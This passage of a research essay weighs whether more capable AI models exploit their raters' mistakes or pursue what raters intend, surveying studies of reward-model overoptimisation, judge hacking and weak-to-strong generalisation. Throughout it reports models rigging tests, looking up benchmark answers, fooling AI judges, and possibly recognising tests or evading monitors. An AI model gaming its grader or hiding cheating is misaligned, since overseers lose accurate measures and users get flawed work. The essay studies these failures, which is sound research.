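A model could also know what a rater wants and not act on it, like Cotra's Alex. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that predicts camera footage, which people use to choose between plans. Suppose the AI knows that a plan would tamper with the cameras, and people ask it whether everything is fine. It could report what it knows or say what someone watching the footage would conclude. The two answers are identical whenever the footage is accurate, so ratings based on accurate footage can't train it to give one rather than the other.

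### What holders of the intent view reply

Belrose and Pope argue that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a model would start acting on them well before it could do anything very dangerous. It would then be motivated to help people keep it acting on those values as it became more powerful. Critics respond that gradient descent wouldn't necessarily preserve those early values, because a more capable model could score well while pursuing many different goals.

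The order in which a model learns skills protects against some exploits better than others. Tampering with an automated test takes skill, so a model might well learn to be helpful before it can tamper. But sounding confident takes almost no skill, so a bias towards confident prose can affect training from the start, while the model is still learning what help is.

The intent view is also more plausible when ratings play a small part in training. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher much more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, responds to their essay in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. He finds many of its optimistic claims fairly plausible for future AI trained like the language models of the time, though he finds some pessimistic accounts plausible too. He thinks those models got most of their behavioural inclinations from pretraining, and that training on ratings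 only adjusted them. If so, a model's inclination to help is mostly in place before raters' mistakes can distort it. This argument weakens as developers train models more heavily on ratings. Byrnes also thinks the essay wouldn't apply to AI trained in a substantially different way, such as systems that learn mainly by reinforcement.

It is also reasonable to reply to Christiano that a model can give useful help without a complete theory of human error. He accepts that goal inference can work in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. Much of what people ask AI models to do is more like the driving case. For these tasks, we can define a mistaken rating as one the rater would take back after checking the facts, and a strong model can often predict which ratings those are.

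This means a model could learn what the rater intends, at least for ordinary tasks, but it doesn't give the model a reason to aim for it. Training still rewards answers according to the hurried rating, even when the model can predict that the rater would later take it back. The intent view therefore holds only if what the model learned in pretraining, or from correct ratings, outweighs the reward for repeating the rater's mistakes.

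## What each view predicts, and which observations cannot tell them apart

Neither argument settles whether stronger models exploit more of a rater's errors or outgrow them, so we need evidence. Much of the available evidence can't distinguish the two views because both predict it, and some of it also fits the competence-only account.

### Seven predictions

The predictions in the table are for models trained equally hard against the same rater. On the competence-only account, capability changes what a model gets right but not how it behaves toward the rater.

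| As capability rises | Exploitation view | Intent view | Competence-only account | Separates all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False approval rate on fixed tasks | Rises | Falls | Flat, or rises if obvious errors disappear first | No |
| Wrong share of approvals on fixed tasks | Falls slowly, or rises | Falls | Falls | No |
| Gap at matched difficulty | Grows | Shrinks | Flat, if errors stay equally easy to spot | Only on that condition |
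| Point in training where actual quality peaks | Earlier | Later, or never | Unchanged, if there is as much left to gain | Only on that condition |
| Agreement with the rater's mistakes | Rises | Falls | Falls | Only on questions every model can answer |
| Choice when stated intent and score conflict | Score more often | Intent more often | Unchanged | Yes |
| Points lost when a known loophole is closed | More | Fewer | Fewer | No |

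Some studies disagree because they measure different things. Rogero lists conflicting results on whether more capable models exploit graders more often, including Zhao and colleagues' finding that more capable coding agents have smaller gaps. But those agents all faced the same tasks, so the competence-only account predicts smaller gaps too. The finding is also compatible with another study's report that stronger models more often choose the score over the instructions.

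### Wrong answers that the rater approves

On the exploitation view, the false approval rate rises with capability because training selects for errors that raters miss. On the intent view, the rate falls with capability because a model whose goal is to give raters what they intend will state its doubts and show its reasoning, which makes its errors easier to catch.

The false approval rate can also rise without exploitation. Suppose the rater approves 10% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. On 100 tasks, a weak model makes 30 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and the rater approves 15 of these 50, or 30%. A strong model makes 4 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, and the rater approves about 10 of these 20, or 50%. The strong model makes fewer errors of both kinds and does nothing to fool the rater, but its false approval rate is higher because a larger share of its errors are subtle.

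Something like this happens with real judges. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 AI models judge one another's answers, without training any of them against the judges. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The stronger model was also a Qwen model, so shared errors may explain part of this drop, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas when a strong model made an early mistake, the rest of its solution tended to be consistent with it.

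Why a wrong answer goes undetected matters for predicting what more training will do, although the harm to the user is the same in every case.

The wrong share of approvals is even less informative on fixed tasks. With accuracy *a*, false approval rate *f* and wrongful rejection rate *n*, the odds that an approved output is wrong are:

(1 − *a*)/*a* × *f*/(1 − *n*)

When accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the first factor falls from 1 to 0.25. If *n* stays the same, *f* has to more than quadruple for the wrong share to rise, which is impossible if *f* starts at 30%. A falling wrong share is good for users, but it would have fallen here even if the rater had mistaken every error by the strong model for a correct answer.

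### Matched difficulty

Matching difficulty removes the effect of stronger models making fewer errors, but it doesn't make their errors as easy to spot as a weaker model's. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a problem's difficulty had no clear effect on how often judges caught wrong answers, so a strong model's errors would probably stay hard to catch on harder tasks. The gap could then grow at matched difficulty without any exploitation.

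Harder tasks can also hide exploitation. The judges were worse at recognising correct answers to difficult problems, partly because they compared those answers with their own faulty solutions. Suppose accuracy stays at 50% and judges accept wrong answers as often as before, but they reject 30% of correct answers instead of 10%. The gap then shrinks by 10 points. This would look like support for the intent view, so a study should report the rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection as well as the gap.

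A good way to isolate exploitation is to measure models of several sizes before and after they train against the rater. Suppose training raises a small model's false approval rate from 30% to 40% and a large model's from 45% to 55%. The large model's errors were harder to catch from the start, but training added 10 points in both cases. A rise to 70% in the large model would instead be evidence that stronger models learn to exploit the rater more.

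Another option is to set tasks that no model can do honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for coding problems to contradict the written specification, and told models that the specification takes priority. Honest success is then zero for every model, so the gap is the share of outputs that pass.

### When actual quality peaks

Training against an imperfect reward model often improves actual quality at first and then harms it. If stronger models find the reward model's mistakes sooner, their quality should peak after less optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this a natural expectation and tests it on two policy sizes.

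An earlier peak can have an innocent explanation, however. For best-of-*n* selection, Gao and colleagues describe the improvement in the gold evaluator's score by:

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, *α* is the initial rate of improvement and *β* governs how quickly further optimisation does harm. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2. A stronger model that starts with better answers may have less to gain. If its *α* is only 0.8, its peak comes at *d* = 1.6, even though *β* hasn't changed. The formula for reinforcement learning has a different shape, but a lower *α* also moves its peak to a smaller *d*. Comparing *β*, or the gap between the two scores at the same *d*, is therefore more informative than comparing the peaks alone.

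### When the rater is wrong or the score conflicts with intent

A model that learns to reproduce its rater's mistakes should agree with the rater even when the rater is wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measured this kind of agreement by training larger models on the labels of smaller ones. On yes-or-no questions, disagreeing with a wrong label means being right, so a more accurate model necessarily agrees with fewer wrong labels. To separate the intent view from the competence-only account, researchers would have to use questions that every model answers correctly before training, then check which models answer them wrongly afterward.

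The kind of error raters make also matters. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that future models will be better at predicting people, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than the larger models in its experiments imitated the mistakes of smaller models.

A more direct test gives the model a choice between what its users or developers want and what it expects to score well. The exploitation view predicts that stronger models will choose the score more often, the intent view less often, and the competence-only account equally often. The models must be able to recognise the conflict and carry out either choice. On the impossible coding tasks, a weak model that tries to rig the tests and fails scores zero, as an honest model does, so evaluators should count attempts as well as successes.

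In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tune two copies of a model on made-up documents that give opposite accounts of what the grader and another party, such as the company's leadership, prefer. They then give both copies the same task, with a prompt that doesn't need to state the conflict. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the more the model is acting on its beliefs about the score.

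Closing a loophole shows how much a model's score depended on it, which can be much less than how often the model used it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests by Cursor, a company that sells coding tools, on programming problems whose solutions were available online or in the project's history. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55 of every 100 tasks, given its success rate of 87.1%. When Cursor blocked access to the answers, the success rate fell by only 14.1 points, which suggests that the model could have solved most of those tasks anyway. A stronger model might lose fewer points even if it looked up just as many answers.

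If stronger models lose more points than weaker ones when the loophole is closed, this supports the exploitation view, provided the change doesn't also block legitimate help. If they lose fewer, they may be less likely to use the loophole when it would help their score, or better able to score well without it.

### Evidence that fits all three accounts

Rising ratings are consistent with every view, because a model can earn higher ratings by doing better work, understanding the rater better or exploiting the rater's mistakes. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves exactly like one pursuing the developer's intent whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

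A gap measured at a single point in time doesn't show a trend. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Scale AI, an evaluation company, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked the site that hosted many of the answers, performance dropped by about 15%. The drop shows that the models benefited from the answers, but not whether stronger models benefited more.

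Comparing one model before and after training, or two models built on the same base, shows the effect of training, not of capability. For example, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models that shared an architecture and pretraining but had different later training.

A single incident shows that an exploit is possible. More incidents involving newer models may just reflect more use. If an older model causes 10 incidents in 10,000 sessions and a newer one causes 50 in 100,000, the newer model has five times as many incidents but half the rate.

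Even a rate of cheating per task is hard to interpret without knowing how easy cheating was. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring over 43 times as often on one set of tasks as on another. METR suggests that this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function, because the tasks were harder or because the software around the model was different. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on a word game whose solution was in a file. Two of them used the solution every time when the file was in plain view, but never when it was slightly harder to find.

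Prompts can also change how often a model cheats. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions.

Finally, a count includes only detected cheating. The AI monitors tested by Zhong and colleagues caught 86–89% of cheating on short programming problems, but only 42–65% on more complex software tasks. Suppose a weak model cheats in 20% of runs and a strong one in 30%, and a monitor catches 88% of the weak model's cheating but only half of the strong model's. The recorded rates would be 17.6% and 15%, wrongly suggesting that the strong model cheats less.

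Researchers can estimate the detection rate by checking a large enough sample of runs by hand. Thaman checked 50 runs that his detector had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but that result is statistically compatible with exploits in nearly 6% of unflagged runs. If the detector flags 3% of a model's runs, the true exploit rate could then be over 8%.

### What else changes from one model to the next

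Stronger models tend to get harder tasks, which can bias a comparison in either direction. Difficulty can lead models to use exploits, as in the cases Rogero reviews, but it can also make an exploit harder to carry out. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models cheated at lower rates on the harder of two coding benchmarks.

Raters often change alongside the models they rate. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a larger policy and a better-designed reward each reduced exploitation, so a developer who changes both can't tell from the combined result which one helped. A larger rater is also not necessarily a better one. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of good and exploitative answers, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than another with 3 billion on most types of exploit.

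Developers also fix loopholes after somebody finds them. A model in training at the AI company Poolside gained 20% on a coding benchmark over a weekend. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* traces the jump to project history that contained the reference solutions, which the company then removed. A later model tested in the repaired environment would have fewer chances to cheat and could look more honest than its predecessor for that reason alone. For a fair comparison, both models have to be tested in the same version of the environment.

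Stronger models may also recognise tests. When Højmark and colleagues stated in the prompt that there was a conflict between user and grader, GPT-5.5 in one case identified this as a test and sided with the user. That response is weak evidence of what the model would do if it thought nobody was checking. Recognising a test can also encourage cheating. Jain describes an agent that failed to reproduce a software bug, inferred that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

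METR raises a similar worry in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If future models show far fewer signs of bad behaviour, they may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. Cheating can also distort the measurement of capability. METR measures capability as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. A graph of cheating against capability could therefore place the same model at very different points on the capability axis, depending on how cheating was scored.

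### Smaller average gaps with worse extremes

The average gap can shrink while the worst cases get worse. Suppose an older model has a gap of 10 points on each of 100 tasks. A newer one has no gap on 95 of them, but on the other five it gets full marks for worthless work, a gap of 100 points. Its average gap is 5 points, half the older model's. Someone who can tolerate small flaws but not a complete failure might prefer the older model.

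Zhao and colleagues inspected the agents' programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but failed together. Stronger models could get much better at joining the parts, which would shrink the average gap, while becoming more likely to cheat on the few tasks where they get stuck. Both views would then be partly right, but the average alone would not show it. Zhao and colleagues also report the 90th percentile of the gap, which helps reveal this pattern.

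### How many outputs a comparison needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether the false approval rate rises from 30% for one model to 40% for another. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size (80% power). With *p*₁ = 0.3, *p*₂ = 0.4 and their average *p* = 0.35, the standard formula for the number of wrong outputs needed per model is:

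[1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The two terms in the square brackets are about 1.32 and 0.56. Their sum squared is 3.56, and dividing by 0.01 gives 356.

Only wrong outputs count towards this total, so if a model is right half the time, researchers need about 712 rated outputs to get 356 wrong ones. At 90% accuracy they need about 3,560, and at 98% about 17,800. Measuring the false approval rate therefore takes more rated outputs as models improve, unless the tasks get harder too.

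When an inexpensive and reliable reference is available, researchers can use it to find the wrong outputs first, then show raters only a selection. Zhou and colleagues generated 64 answers to each problem and, where possible, gave the judges four right and four wrong ones. Selecting answers this way saves raters time, but human raters who see unusually many wrong answers might become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

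Several wrong answers to the same problem also provide less information than the same number of wrong answers to different problems, because a rater who misses one may well miss the others. With four wrong answers per problem and a correlation of 0.3 between the rater's verdicts on them, the required number of wrong outputs rises from 356 to about 676.

Comparing two model sizes before and after training requires even more data. Researchers need roughly 700 independent wrong outputs in each of the four groups to detect that training raises the large model's false approval rate by 10 percentage points more than the small model's. With only 40 wrong outputs per model, even a simple comparison of two models would reliably detect a rise from 30% only if the rate reached about 60%.

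## Experiments that change model size while the rater stays fixed

Training models of several sizes against the same rater can show how capability affects the gap. This is expensive if people judge actual helpfulness, because they would have to make a huge number of careful judgements to check each model's ratings at many points in training.

### A large evaluator in place of the truth

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold evaluator, as the true quality of an answer. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models to predict its labels. They then trained a policy only on the scores of a small reward model, the rater, and had the gold evaluator score the same outputs to measure how much the policy had actually improved. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers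 usually make the gold evaluator much larger than the rater because human preferences are too complex for a real reward model to capture fully.

This makes the ground truth easy to check, but it also defines good as whatever the gold evaluator scores highly, so the experiment can't detect a policy that both evaluators overrate. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since the labels people give can also differ from what they want.

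They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point as a KL divergence. For each answer the trained policy gives, compare its probability now with its probability before training, then average the logarithm of that ratio:

KL = average of log(probability now ÷ probability before)

If a policy now always gives an answer that it used to give half the time, the KL is log 2, or about 0.69. If it used to give that answer once in a thousand attempts, the KL is 6.9. KL is an imperfect measure of optimisation pressure, because a policy can change a lot in ways that affect neither score. Reinforcement learning also produces a far larger KL than best-of-*n* selection for the same improvement, so KL comparisons only make sense within one method.

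For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the improvement in the gold score follows this curve:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

As before, *d* is the square root of the KL, *α* controls the early improvement and *β* the later harm. The curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1), where its height is *βd*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, the peak is at a KL of about 7.4 and the improvement there is 1.36. In the experiments, *α* was nearly the same for raters of every size, while *β* fell as the rater got larger. Lowering *β* to 0.4 while keeping *α* at 1 moves the peak to a KL of about 20 and raises the improvement there to 1.79.

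### Larger policies against the same rater

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four reinforcement learning environments with deliberately flawed rewards. They varied the agents' capability through model size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply.

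Those jumps support the argument that good behaviour in a weak model is little evidence of good behaviour in a stronger one. But longer training adds optimisation pressure, so not all of the study's comparisons isolate capability. Agents that learn from reward alone also lack the knowledge of human wishes that, according to the intent view, a language model gets from pretraining.

Gao and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small rater. The larger model improved less from training, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence from their starting points, and the gap between the rater's score and the gold score was also almost the same. A second comparison with a much larger rater gave similar results.

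If the curve describes both policies, *α* and *β* must both have been lower for the larger one, by the same proportion, so training both helped and harmed it less. The competence-only account predicts roughly this for a model that starts with better answers.

However, Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and say they may have missed a trend. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a rater deliberately, and warned that the pattern might not hold once models could.

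In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to policies with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. Again, larger policies gained less from training against a fixed reward model, this time on benchmarks such as maths and coding. This could mean either that the larger policies had less left to learn, or that more of their training went into raising the reward model's score without improving their answers.

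Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation more directly. They trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to mark the answers against a checklist. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of the judge's newly credited checklist items that all three models on a stronger panel rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three policy sizes. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter policy with a much better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Exploitation therefore depended heavily on the judge and hardly at all on policy size over this range.

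This result is a little worse for the intent view than it looks. The share is the fraction of approvals that were wrong, and greater competence alone should lower it on fixed questions. Since it didn't fall, either the extra size added little competence on these checklist items or the larger policies' errors were more convincing.

### Smaller models and the length of answers

The most encouraging result for the intent view comes from an experiment without a separate rater. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on a fixed set of recorded preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two similar methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth.

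Under the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point, and its summaries began to get worse almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to this. Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well an answer's length alone predicted how much more likely training had made that answer. Length was a much better predictor for the smallest model than for the other two. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features of the data. On this evidence, a stronger model can learn a richer idea of quality from the same preferences, and the intent view depends on this.

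But with DPO, the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger rater. Gao and colleagues found that larger raters are harder to exploit, which could explain much of the improvement.

### Four sizes of story writer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, again used a separate rater and tested four policy sizes on writing short stories, a task with no right answer. They made a gold evaluator by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair got more votes. On new pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges.

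In the comparison of policy sizes, a 4-billion-parameter judge rated policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge picked the one it considered better, and training shifted the policy towards that story. The researchers assessed the policies every 10 steps for about 460 steps and reported quality as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

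The study compared reasoning judges, which write out their thinking before choosing a story, with answer-only judges, which name the winner immediately. On pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size.

With the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies reached their best gold ratings near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The largest policy had the highest peak of the four, but the gold ratings of its stories then fell. Larger policies peaked earlier, as the exploitation view predicts.

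With the answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1736 Elo at step 450, compared with 1488 for the 4-billion-parameter policy at step 420. If larger policies were finding more of this judge's errors, the errors weren't harmful enough to make gold ratings decline early.

Between steps 320 and 460, after the gold rating of the 4-billion-parameter policy with the reasoning judge had peaked, it fell by 301 Elo points while the judge's rating rose by 163. With these differences, the judge would prefer a story from the later version over one from the earlier version about 72% of the time, and the gold evaluator only about 15% of the time.

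Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their curves don't identify the cause. If larger policies change more with each training step, the 8-billion-parameter policy could have changed as much by step 130 as the 4-billion-parameter policy had by step 320. Comparing the policies at equal KL would help, but the researchers don't rely on the surviving KL records because these had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways they couldn't fully reconstruct. They also trained each combination of policy and judge only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

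The contrast between the judges is hard to explain as well. The researchers trained the two kinds by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be what made one judge easier to exploit. The gold evaluator was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges that score similarly. For two of the combinations, a different, much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the story from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

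Another, more basic reason to doubt the gold ratings is that some of the apparent improvement in this study could be exploitation of the gold evaluator. When the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line. Somebody reading several of these stories would probably find this tiresome, yet the gold evaluator rated them highly.

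Even if the gold ratings are right, higher ratings for larger policies aren't much evidence for the intent view, because larger models write better stories anyway. We also can't calculate the gap by subtracting one rating from the other, because the judge and the gold evaluator have separate Elo scales. The timing of the peaks is more informative, and it depends on the judge.

### False approvals before and after training

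Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, avoids relying on a fallible gold evaluator by using school maths problems with known answers. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against several AI judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing of policy and judge at which the judge approved 80% of right answers, then tracked how many wrong answers passed it.

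The table shows the results for the four judges that rated both policies. The false approval rates come from answers sampled during training, and the later figure is an average over steps 101 to 150. The gap is the judge's approval rate minus the policy's accuracy, measured on separate test problems at the start and at step 150.

| Judge | False approval rate, 0.5B policy | False approval rate, 1.5B policy | Gap, 0.5B policy | Gap, 1.5B policy |
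|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% | 35 → 91 points | 17 → 56 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% → 91% | 54% → 91% | 27 → 80 points | 4 → 49 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% | 24 → 66 points | 8 → 31 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% | 14 → 25 points | 5 → 17 points |

Before training, every judge missed more of the larger policy's errors, which fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Training then raised the larger policy's false approval rate by less than the smaller policy's with three of the judges, and by about the same amount with the strongest. The larger policy's rate had less room to rise, but adjusting for this doesn't show a consistent disadvantage for the larger policy. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, training produced 82% of the possible increase for the smaller policy and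 65% for the larger one. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 37% and 41%.

The larger policy also had a smaller gap throughout, partly because it initially got 61% of the test problems right, compared with 33% for the smaller policy. The competence-only account would predict that advantage.

With the strongest judge, the larger policy used up half of the available room in about 90 steps and the smaller in about 192, which fits the exploitation view. Wang doesn't attribute this difference to policy size. The halfway mark was just above the level at which both policies settled, so a small difference could greatly change when they reached it, and at a lower threshold of 30%, the times were 45 and 49 steps.

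Simple errors were enough to fool the judges. In one wrong answer that the strongest judge accepted, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The judges' mistakes seem to have held back the larger policy. When Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, an improvement that none of the judges reliably produced. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even when it was rewarded for correct answers.

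Both policies were tiny by current standards, and each pairing had only two to four training runs. The experiment is good evidence that tripling a small model's size doesn't necessarily make it learn to exploit a judge more. We can't infer from it what would happen with a model that can reason about how the judge works.

### What the rater can support

In Wang's experiment, a judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones predicted how badly training would fool it better than the difference in ability between judge and policy did. The correlations were −0.69 and −0.30, respectively, across 12 pairings. But with so few pairings, Wang couldn't establish that the judge's ability mattered more. Other studies also find benefits from larger raters. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, Raychev and colleagues got the best stories from their largest answer-only judge, which had 14 billion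 parameters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports higher gold scores with 160-million-parameter reward models than with 70-million-parameter ones.

The data used to train the rater matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat training as choosing good answers from a pool with the help of a limited number of comparisons. In their model, the true improvement can be at most:

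*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *σ* is how much the answers vary in true quality, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of known responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At first, *K* is the smaller term, so more optimisation can improve true quality. Once *K* exceeds the other term, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, although the rating can keep rising.

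With 300,000 comparisons and a *p* of 1%, the limit takes effect at a KL of about 8.7. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that to about 11, but would increase the maximum improvement by only 12%.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained raters with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The raters then selected answers written by one 4-billion-parameter policy. For the smallest rater, a curve proportional to the square root of log *M*, plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in improvement, while a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The exact curve is therefore less certain than the rapidly diminishing returns from extra comparisons.

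The experiment didn't train the policy or vary its size, but the formula suggests why larger policies often gain less. If a strong policy's answers are all fairly good, they vary less in quality. This makes *σ* smaller, so having the rater choose among them helps less. That could explain the smaller gains that Gao and Hou and their colleagues found, without any extra exploitation.

However, using a larger rater doesn't always help. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges responses with no real content, along with the correct answers for comparison. Among Qwen2.5 judges, the smallest approved the fewest of these empty responses, but it was nearly useless on ordinary answers. False approvals rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, then rose again at 32 and 72 billion. On average, the 72-billion-parameter judge approved 67%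 of the empty responses and the 7-billion-parameter judge approved 13%, although the larger judge agreed more closely with people on ordinary answers.

A test on ordinary answers can therefore miss the errors that matter once a policy starts optimising for the judge's approval. Raychev and colleagues saw a similar problem while training a reasoning judge. An earlier version of the judge that agreed with the gold evaluator 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

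### What a full grid would add

Raychev and colleagues varied the policy's size with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and the judge's size with a 4-billion-parameter policy. They didn't test other combinations, so their results don't show why the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked early. A policy of that size may find any judge's errors quickly, or this one may have found them quickly because it was twice the judge's size.

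The second explanation has some support. With a reasoning judge of its own size, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, but with an 8-billion-parameter judge it was still at its best at step 460. A useful next test would be to train the 8-billion-parameter policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge. If its peak also moved towards the end of training, developers might prevent early declines by improving policies and raters together. If the peak stayed near step 130, the exploitation view would have more support, because the early decline would have persisted even with a judge larger than the policy.

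Raychev and colleagues tested 16 of the 40 possible combinations of four policy sizes, five judge sizes and two kinds of judge. Running all 40 three times each would take 120 training runs. To separate the three accounts, researchers would also need to measure false approvals before and after training, compare policies at equal KL, and give larger policies harder tasks. Using a gold evaluator from a different model family, and having people check some of its verdicts, would make it less likely that the policy and both evaluators shared the same blind spots.

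The most valuable pairings to test would be those where the policy is clearly more capable than its judge, because the exploitation view predicts the most trouble there. Only one of Wang's 12 pairings had a judge smaller than the policy, and even that judge could solve the maths problems about as well as the policy.

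## Whether stronger models pursue the rater's intent or the rater's score

A model that can identify what its rater wants can still give whichever answer scores best. Counting the errors a judge misses doesn't show whether this is happening, especially with small models, which may be unable to identify either the rater's intent or the highest-scoring answer. Researchers have tried to find out by training models on flawed labels, changing the information models have about their grader, and telling models not to cheat.

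### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI made the rater worse at the task than the model it was training. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels alone. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

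share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor gets 60% right and the ceiling is 90%, a student that gets 75% right has recovered half of the difference, and one that only reproduces its supervisor's answers has recovered none of it.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by amounts that varied widely between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the difference. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share. When predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This last task is the job of a reward model, so it is the most relevant to rated helpfulness. Burns and colleagues couldn't explain why its results were so much worse.

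The experiment also tells us about the gap. Suppose the supervisor rates the student by checking whether their answers match. The student's rating is then its agreement with the supervisor. If the supervisor gets a share *E* of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the student gives the same wrong answer to a share *c* of those, then:

gap = agreement − accuracy = *Ec* − *E*(1 − *c*) = *E*(2*c* − 1)

Subtracting a student's accuracy from its agreement with the supervisor gives a gap that depends only on the questions the supervisor gets wrong, because the other questions add equally to both. If the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, a student that repeats 70% of its errors has a gap of 12 points, and one that repeats 40% has a gap of minus 6 points.

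Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors, even though training rewarded them for matching the labels and they had more capacity to do so. By this formula, the gap shrank as students got larger. The intent view predicts this, but so does the competence-only account, because more accurate students necessarily repeat fewer errors.

Changes in the student's accuracy during training are harder to explain by competence alone. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose at first, then began to fall before it had seen every training example once, as it learned errors it had previously avoided. When the two models were closer in ability, accuracy typically kept rising. This pattern seems to count against the intent view, but the decline can't be attributed to the student's strength alone, because a large difference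 in ability often means a particularly weak supervisor, whose labels contain more errors to learn.

### When errors are easy to copy

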